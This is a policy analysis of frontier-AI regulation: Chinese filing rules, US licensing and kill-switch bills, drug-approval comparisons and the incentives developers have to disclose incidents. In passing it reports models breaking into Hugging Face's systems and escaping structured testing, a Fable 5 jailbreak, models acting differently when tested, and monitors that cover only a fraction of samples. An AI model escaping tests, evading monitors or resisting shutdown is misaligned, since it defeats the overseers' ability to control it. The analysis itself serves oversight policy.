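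Other plans are at an early stage. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a state-led safety benchmark begun in July targets problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. In November, officials described standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, partly because of the risk that it could escape human control. AiSeek, summarising press reports in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), found no timetable.

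So far, filing has expanded mostly to new kinds of products. The autumn list included three services that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. Companion services also have their own rules, which ban virtual partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same issue covers a standards body's report on AI agents, which identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards.

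The duty to report incidents also centres on content. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, retrain the model and tell the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with its service. An emergency response standard, which AI Safety in China covered in late 2025, sorts incidents into four levels of severity but does not explicitly deal with frontier risks. If a Chinese model broke into another company's systems during an internal test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Article 14 would probably not apply, because the developer would not be providing a public service. General cybersecurity law might still require a report.

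The CAC is far more active against content on services that are already running. By July 2026 one campaign had penalised more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Does filing slow Chinese developers?

The filing requirement clearly delayed public launches at first. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* blames heavy regulation for China's late start. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. Companies still complain of the burden. According to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), when Zhipu applied to sell shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors that it had to comply with at least half a dozen sets of AI rules and could not be sure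 of always satisfying regulators.

A wait of two to five months would greatly slow a developer's releases if it applied to every model. Zhipu released one model in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, which Bloomberg called "iterating fast", as quoted in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). The company could hardly have kept that pace if each version had needed a new filing. Updates to a model family already filed and downloads of open weights mostly avoid the process, so Zhipu's pace doesn't show that officials work quickly.

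Filing also does little to explain why Chinese models trail American ones. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. A chip shortage slows the training of every model, while filing affects only those offered to the mainland public.

Filing is probably hardest on a start-up launching its first chatbot with its own model, because it has no previously filed model family to update and may have no other income while it waits. It can avoid most of the delay by building on another company's filed model and registering locally, but it then depends on a competitor.

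## Proposals for a licence set by law, and the example of drug approval

China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the public by refusing the company's filing. No US statute gives officials that power over frontier models, so in 2026 they relied on requests and export controls. Members of Congress, Anthropic and the Center for American Progress have all proposed laws that would give the government power over these models. Most of the proposals would let it stop a dangerous model, but few would make every covered model wait for approval.

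### A duty to take part in testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* that September. It would cover any system that took more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in California's law. The developer would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and provide the model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

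The department would send the developer a report on the model's risks, and a developer that had cooperated could release it even if the model failed the tests. But the bill sets no deadline for testing and doesn't make clear whether a developer may launch before the tests finish. If the department decided that taking part required waiting for the report, slow testing could hold back a model indefinitely, and the bill creates no appeal process.

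The bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so it would cover the open models that the White House's August framework exempts. The energy secretary would have to recommend permanent rules, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days. The bill would therefore mainly be a way to gather evidence for a later decision about licences.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

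Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July with Lori Trahan and other members of both parties. The July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk of catastrophe, with the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as California's SB 53. The power extends to training and internal use, which most release rules do not cover.

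The secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

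Much of the evidence would come from outside assessors. The largest developers would have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, and the assessor would report at least every six months. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

A legal process would not necessarily have been faster than the improvised one. If Commerce had used this power against Fable 5 on 12 June, the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July, and a final order issued that day could have lasted until 25 October. That is 135 days without a renewal, whereas Fable 5 was actually offline for 19 days. Anthropic could have ended the order sooner by fixing the problem and asking the secretary to lift it, because the secretary must answer such a request within 14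 days.

The bigger difference is that Commerce would have struggled to justify the order. It would have needed to show that the jailbreak posed an imminent danger of catastrophe, even though weaker models could match its results. Commerce would also have had to give Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait.

Under the July text, however, federal officials would have to use its procedure only when restricting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and they could still give a different reason. Lutnick's June letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, so Commerce might have been able to issue the same export controls even with the FRONTIER Act in force.

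### Shutdown after an incident

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which he wrote with Representative Nathaniel Moran, on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut a model down. Under the bill's text, the homeland security secretary could order a developer to take such steps after one of four kinds of incident:

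- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended behaviour that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The developer could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and no answer after five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force during the secretary's review, and the bill sets no expiry date for the order.

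Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have met any of these conditions. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify, because the bill excludes behaviour during structured testing and a court might have to decide whether a test is still structured once the models have escaped from it.

### Proposals from Anthropic and the Center for American Progress

Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers several options in its *Advanced AI Framework*. An agency could review reports from the developer and an independent evaluator. It could act if reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the evidence showed a significant catastrophic risk despite the model's safeguards. It could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

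One suggested limit would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would make a repeat of June's shutdown less likely, which is in Anthropic's interest, but officials could not act if the evaluator missed a danger. Another option would require the agency to go to court but allow temporary measures in urgent cases.

Anthropic made the same general argument when the June export controls led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it supported a power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI's proposal is weaker because its evaluator could not block a release. The institute adds that policymakers would still have to build much of the system the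 plan relies on, including the organisations to do the assessments.

The Center for American Progress wants its safeguards to cover open models and to apply whatever legal authority the president uses. Export controls would then also need public disclosure and court review, which would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act. But the proposal doesn't say what would justify a restriction or how long one could last.

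| Proposal | Trigger | Evidence | Time limit | Appeal | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Training above 10^26 operations | Government tests | None for testing | None specified | At least $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written findings, with help from outside assessors | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing, then federal courts | Up to $10 million per violation per day; prison for wilful violations |
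| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | The government's finding that it happened | None for the order | Petition to the secretary; appeals court | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Anthropic's framework | Inadequate evaluation or a significant catastrophic risk | Reports by the developer and an independent evaluator | None set | Fast court review | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on existing models |
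| Center for American Progress | Not set | Not set, but disclosure is mandatory | Temporary; length not set | Courts, and possibly an override by Congress | Not set |

### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

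The Senate was no closer to passing a law. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a kill-switch bill, but it had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would let the government block models and give AI companies a legal duty of care. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed banning superintelligence (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

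Stronger proposals followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before release. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden much of California's and New York's.

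This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations have instead gone to court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Their suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders.

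A court can order a company to stop without waiting for Congress, but this suit faces obstacles. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must generally show that they lost money or property. If they won, the judge would also have to decide which models the order covered and what evidence would be enough to lift it. A licensing law would normally settle both questions in advance.

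### How a drug gets approved

Supporters and critics of a licence both use the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example, as Hassett did in May. Under a 1938 law, a company submitted evidence of safety and could normally start selling a new drug after 60 days if the FDA did not object. Congress introduced the present system in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies now need the FDA's approval before they can sell a new drug, and must show that it works.

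A new drug usually goes through these steps:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then tells the FDA that it plans to test it in people. It can start after 30 days unless the agency objects.
2. Phase 1 trials, often with 20 to 100 people, look for a safe dose.
3. Phase 2 trials, with up to several hundred patients, look for side effects and early signs that the drug works.
4. Phase 3 trials, often with 300 to 3,000 patients, usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment.
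5. The company submits its results, and FDA staff decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
6. After approval, the company reports side effects. The FDA can require warnings or further studies, or withdraw the drug.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 set a timetable for the final decision. Companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and the FDA aims to finish most reviews by a target date. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is ten months after an initial 60-day check. If the FDA misses the date, the drug is not automatically approved.

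The extra money seems to have sped up approvals. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

Evidence of benefit can shorten the wait further. A drug that would greatly improve the treatment of a serious disease can get priority review, which cuts the target review time from ten months to six. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company does more trials after the drug goes on sale.

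Good evidence about a risk can also help an application, because the FDA can attach conditions that address the risk. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to keep pregnant women from taking it. Releasing an AI model only to vetted users follows the same logic.

Early approval can be hard to reverse, however. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial, reported in 2019, showed no clear benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

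### Do review deadlines make drugs less safe?

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) studied how review deadlines affected drug safety in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that after 1992 the FDA's approvals clustered in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

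| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times as high | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times as high | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| The company stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times as high | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such serious problems. The odds of withdrawal might have been anywhere from 30% higher to more than 20 times as high.

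FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study contained data errors and that the differences were not statistically significant in the agency's own analysis. Carpenter and his co-authors stood by their conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and three other researchers, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

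Deadlines may not be the whole explanation, because a drug with a difficult safety record probably takes longer to review. The overall rate of safety withdrawals also changed little. The General Accounting Office found that companies had withdrawn, for safety reasons, 3.10% of drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Deadlines may have made some last-minute decisions worse while the additional reviewers improved other decisions.

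This is a reason to be careful with the 30-day limit in the June order. A reviewer who finds a problem on day 28 has two days to approve the model, refuse it or ignore the problem. A law could allow one short extension if the reviewer gives written reasons, and could fund enough testers to make extensions rare.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine what they call approval regulation, in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants a licence based at least partly on the results. They conclude that a simple copy of this system would suit frontier models poorly, though better tests and experience with other AI rules could improve the fit.

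Drug approval and AI licensing are most alike in the incentives of the companies involved. Drug companies and AI developers both know more about their products than the government or the public does, and both earn money by selling early. Requiring a licence gives them a strong reason to produce evidence before selling.

Regulators would struggle to define the product being approved. A tablet has fixed ingredients, while a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards every week. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model with different safeguards, so a regulator that approved one would have learned little about the other. Drug companies need further approval for important changes, and an AI law could require the same of developers, but it would have to define which changes are important.

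The tests also lack clear endpoints, the outcomes a trial is designed to measure. A cancer trial can measure how long patients live, but no test directly measures the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Experts can't put reliable probabilities on many of the possible harms. Mythos 5.2 might also behave differently if it detects signs that it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

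A drug company gets little use from an unapproved drug, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code and build its successor. A licence required only for release would not cover this internal use. Drug law applies earlier, because the FDA can object before the first human trial. The closest equivalent for AI would be a review before staff can use a model. OpenAI now carries out such a review itself.

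A model can also harm people who never chose to use it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. A company can stop selling a drug and recall what remains, but nobody can recall model weights that people have already copied.

### The case for and against a licence

Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. The FDA gets nearly half its budget from industry fees, and an AI regulator would probably hire from the few companies that know how frontier models work. This is a serious problem, but it also exists under the present arrangement, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a framework that the public still can't read. A law could require published criteria and written decisions, which would at least make favouritism easier to detect.

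A stronger objection is that reviews would delay releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of GPT-6 Astra, so a ten-month review would have taken longer than the model stayed current. Officials also tend to get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful, which encourages them to be too cautious. Supporters reply that testing a model takes days or weeks, while drug trials take years, and that a fixed deadline is better than an open-ended request from the White House. Rep. Lieu's office said in a statement that developers able to monitor and shut down their agents "will ship faster", though it is too early to know whether they will.

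Small firms are easier to protect, because a law can exempt them or waive their fees. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill covers only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The FDA charged about $4.3 million for a full application in fiscal year 2025 and can waive the fee for a small company's first drug. A similar fee would matter little to a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

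Exempting small firms can mean that dangerous models aren't covered, though. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials can raise the thresholds for computing and company size but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a model as capable as Mythos Preview could fall below the computing threshold. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's abilities may eventually make more sense.

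According to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the White House has warned that regulation could hurt the United States in its competition with China. A US licence could cover foreign services sold to Americans, but it could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights abroad. But delaying a model's public release doesn't stop its American developer or the US government from using it, and it gives foreign companies less chance to copy the model's abilities through distillation. A short review would probably reduce the US lead only slightly, but a long one could reduce it more, because developers need revenue to pay for the next model.

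The larger problem with a licence is that a developer would have to show that its model is safe enough, and current tests can't reliably show this. A strict regulator would refuse nearly every model, while a lenient one would approve models it did not understand. For models that stay on a developer's own servers, mandatory testing and a power to stop a release on specific evidence seem better for now, because officials can still act after release if they missed something. The case for a licence is much stronger for open-weight models, because their release can't be undone.

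## When a developer gains or loses time by disclosing

Mandatory testing and licences both depend on what developers tell the government about their models. A developer that finds a problem shortly before launch can report it and risk a delay, or launch and hope that nobody else finds it.

### What silence costs

Suppose the developer cares only about days of lost sales. Let D be the delay if it discloses the problem and E the time its model will be offline if the problem emerges after launch. Let p be the chance that the problem emerges, and F the penalty for having concealed it, converted into days of lost sales. Disclosure costs D, and silence costs p × (E + F) on average, so disclosure pays when

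D < p × (E + F)

If D is GPT-5.6's thirteen days and E is Fable 5's nineteen days offline, a developer facing no penalty gains by disclosing only if p is above 13/19, or about 68%. A penalty worth ten days of sales lowers that threshold to 13/29, or about 45%.

These figures only illustrate the choice. Anthropic had shared Fable 5 with government testers before launch, and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak afterwards, so Fable 5 is not a case of concealment. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5.6's thirteen days was a delay.

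The inequality leaves out some reasons to disclose. If the developer needs ten days to fix the problem anyway, a thirteen-day review delays the release by only three more days. The inequality also omits harm to other people, so a company that cares about the victims of a cyberattack should disclose at a lower p than the inequality requires.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that concealment shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but can't lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will also say so. This process, known as unravelling, continues until buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty.

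In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for what he calls persuasion games, such as a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. The regulator's best response to missing information is "extreme skepticism". If this worked for AI, officials could treat a model without test results as the most dangerous kind, and developers would gain nothing by hiding a problem.

The argument requires claims that others can easily check, such as a count of apples. But nobody can confirm that a model has no universal jailbreak. A tester can only report that a search of a certain length didn't find one, and UK AISI kept finding new ones in GPT-5.6.

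The regulator also has to know that the developer has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines cases where the seller's own research is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with bad results can then stay silent and look like one that learned nothing. Suppose that of ten developers, four publish reassuring results, three have alarming results, and three have unclear ones. If the last six stay silent, a regulator that assumes every silent developer has alarming results will be wrong in half the cases.

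Finally, the unravelling argument holds only if the act of disclosing itself has almost no downside. A delay for a dangerous model doesn't break the argument, because it is like buyers paying less for a half-empty box. But if any disclosure starts a review, a developer with a safe model may also withhold information to avoid the wait. The risk of lawsuits can also discourage disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only four of 13 companies tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. It notes that publishing capability results helps sell a model, while publishing risks could increase liability. The index came out just before California's disclosure law took effect, so the share may have risen since.

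Good and bad news about a frontier model are also hard to separate. A model's ability to write exploits worries regulators but impresses customers, so its developer has a reason to publicise that ability and say less about weak safeguards.

### Warnings that speed up competitors

Competitors can also learn from a public warning that they are behind. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory with verified evidence of a danger. If it publishes, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. In the model, laboratories with a valuable lead withhold warnings more often because they have the most to lose.

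Ding works through an example with invented numbers. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of advanced laboratories that have found a danger publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Nearly doubling the reward raises the publication rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could publish warnings.

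A confidential channel to defenders works better in this example. When Ding adds one alongside public warnings, at the moderate reward, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. About 31% of advanced laboratories report through one channel or the other, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

There is little evidence for this effect. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI did start work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This shows that it reacts to news of progress, but the rumours were not a safety warning.

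Other research suggests that competition makes laboratories less willing to accept delays. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when one laboratory slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. The more laboratories there are in the model, the more safety each must gain to accept another month of delay. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that those who are losing face a similar pressure, but its race was short and simplified, and its main findings came from unplanned analyses.

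### What aviation learned about immunity

Aviation has rewarded people for reporting safety problems for longer than any other field. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) punishes pilots who break its rules but also needs to hear about their mistakes. According to the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), many near-collisions before 1968 went unreported because the people involved feared punishment. The agency therefore gave immunity to anyone involved in a reported near-collision.

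The FAA tried a broader reporting programme in 1975, after an airliner crash killed 92 people. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they didn't trust the FAA (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, took over as a neutral intermediary. It received the reports, removed the names and looked for patterns. The designers had expected 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

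Immunity made enforcement harder. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, complained that immunity had blocked 116 actions against airline pilots over two years, while the agency completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. A congressional critic replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA in time.

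The two sides compromised. Since 1979 the FAA has protected only the person who files a report. It can still record a violation but waives the penalty. NASA lists the current limits: the violation must be inadvertent, the report can't concern a crime or an accident, the person must have had no violation in the past five years, and the report must arrive within 10 days.

Reporting continued to grow after immunity was narrowed. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes an increase from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year. Some of that must reflect more flying, but narrower immunity clearly didn't ruin the system. Confidentiality may matter as much as immunity, and the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46E* records no breach of confidentiality in the more than 34 years that NASA had run the system.

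More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* describes a rise in reported cases of aircraft flying too close together, from 1,895 to 4,394 in a year. The FAA attributed the rise to a new, partly automated reporting system that did not punish people. Other agencies weren't fully convinced, because errors had also risen at sites that already had computerised reporting. A rise in reported AI incidents could likewise reflect better reporting, more incidents, or both.

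The aviation system is a better model for an AI company's employees than for the company itself. Shackelford's *Changes to the Aviation Safety Reporting Program Increase Opportunities for Mechanics* explains that the waiver covers only individuals. Companies have a separate programme for voluntary disclosure. Anonymity would also be hard to copy because there are thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers. Removing OpenAI's name from a report about the Hugging Face break-in would have done little to hide the company's identity.

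### Reasons not to look

A penalty for concealment can discourage testing. If the chance of discovery is 55% in the earlier example with a ten-day penalty, a developer that knows about a problem expects to lose 16 days by hiding it (0.55 × 29) and 13 by disclosing it, so it discloses. If it never ran the test, it has concealed nothing, so the penalty doesn't apply and its expected loss is 10.5 days (0.55 × 19). When the chance of discovery is between 45% and 68%, a developer would disclose a problem it knew about, but it expects to lose less time by not testing.

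Developers have good reasons to test anyway, since they want their products to work and need to know what they have built, so the temptation is more likely to affect how thoroughly they test than whether they test at all. *Expert Survey* (2025) notes that regulation can give a developer a reason to make its model look less capable than it is. A short test with poor tools would make the model look less capable without anyone lying.

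Developers face a similar choice about how much to monitor. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases. If the monitors chose samples at random and never missed anything in them, they would have a 20% chance of catching a behaviour that occurred in one sample and an 89% chance of catching one that occurred in ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Outsiders can find some of what the monitors miss. Data from Transluce moved the earliest known activity by the agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. There is no evidence that OpenAI kept its coverage low to avoid bad news, and monitoring every sample costs more.

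Aviation rules address deliberate ignorance through the reporting deadline. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* explains that the 10 days can run from when a person became aware of a violation or should have become aware of it. A similar rule for AI would hold a developer responsible for warning signs that a reasonable company would have followed up. It would also lead to arguments over hindsight, because a strange message between agents looks more important after a break-in than before.

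### Small steps and internal use

If only a large advance triggers a review, a developer can avoid review by splitting the advance into several releases. Suppose a rule requires review of any model that is at least 10% better than the previous one on some test. Five releases that each improve by 8% would not be reviewed, but the last model would be about 47% better than the one the developer started with (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47).

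Regulators can prevent this by comparing each model with the last one they reviewed, or by using a fixed level of ability, as the June order appears to do. They would still need to know what had changed. The transparency index found that six companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, did not disclose how they number or track model versions.

Small releases also have advantages, because each one exposes the public to fewer changes at once and lets the developer learn from it before the next. A rule that delayed every update would encourage companies to save changes for one large, riskier launch.

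The developer can also avoid a release review by not releasing the model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a company's internal capabilities bring profit and risk only once they are deployed, after a lag. The simplification is useful for studying races, but the Hugging Face break-in caused harm while the main model involved was still unreleased. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites METR's argument that testing just before public release is inadequate because the risk starts earlier.

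A developer may also use a model internally before finishing its own checks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory whose executive safety team can allow temporary internal use before a full audit is complete. Tightening the rules for release but not for internal use would make this kind of use more attractive.

### Clocks, protection and penalties

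A government can make disclosure worthwhile for a developer by shortening the delay or raising the penalty. The table keeps E at 19 days and converts fines into days of a company's total revenue.

| Rule | D | F | Chance of discovery above which disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 13 | 0 | 68% |
| California's highest penalty for one violation, for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue | 13 | 0.7 | 66% |
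| The EU's highest fine, 3% of yearly turnover | 13 | 11 | 43% |
| Five-day review, no penalty | 5 | 0 | 26% |
| Thirty-day review, no penalty | 30 | 0 | Disclosure never pays |

In this example, cutting the review to five days encourages disclosure more than the EU's highest fine does. With a thirty-day review and no penalty, a developer would lose less by staying silent than by disclosing, even if it were certain to be caught.

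**Fixed review clocks** limit D and let a company plan around it. The clock should start only when the file is complete, or developers could submit too little and wait for time to run out. A very short clock also risks rushed approvals, which drug-review deadlines may have caused. Five days might be enough to check a reported jailbreak, but not to assess a new model.

Protections for those who report problems reduce the other risks of disclosure, such as penalties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that would give reduced penalties or immunity to companies that find a problem through systematic audits, disclose it promptly and correct it. Serious or bad-faith cases would not qualify. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that EU aviation law combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting, so a government can do both.

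Who receives the report also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues for separating investigators from regulators, as aviation does. By that standard, the Commerce Department is poorly suited to receive disclosures, because it both tests models and used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers may be more willing to host outside assessors if the findings stay private, but would then face no public pressure to fix serious problems. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and restricting sensitive details to trusted technical bodies.

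Penalties for concealment work only if someone discovers the concealment and the law covers it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models the effect of a reporting duty as dependent on the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a usable form, multiplied by the company's exposure to enforcement. A narrow duty with weak follow-up therefore has little effect, however large the fine. Whistleblower protection and outside testing raise the chance of discovery, which also gives the developer more reason to look for problems.

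The best approach probably combines a confidential report to a body that can't punish the developer, a review that takes a few days and covers only the reported flaw, and a substantial penalty for hiding what the developer knew or should have known. If an honest report leads to a review of the whole model, the delay becomes unpredictable again, and other developers have a reason not to report flaws.
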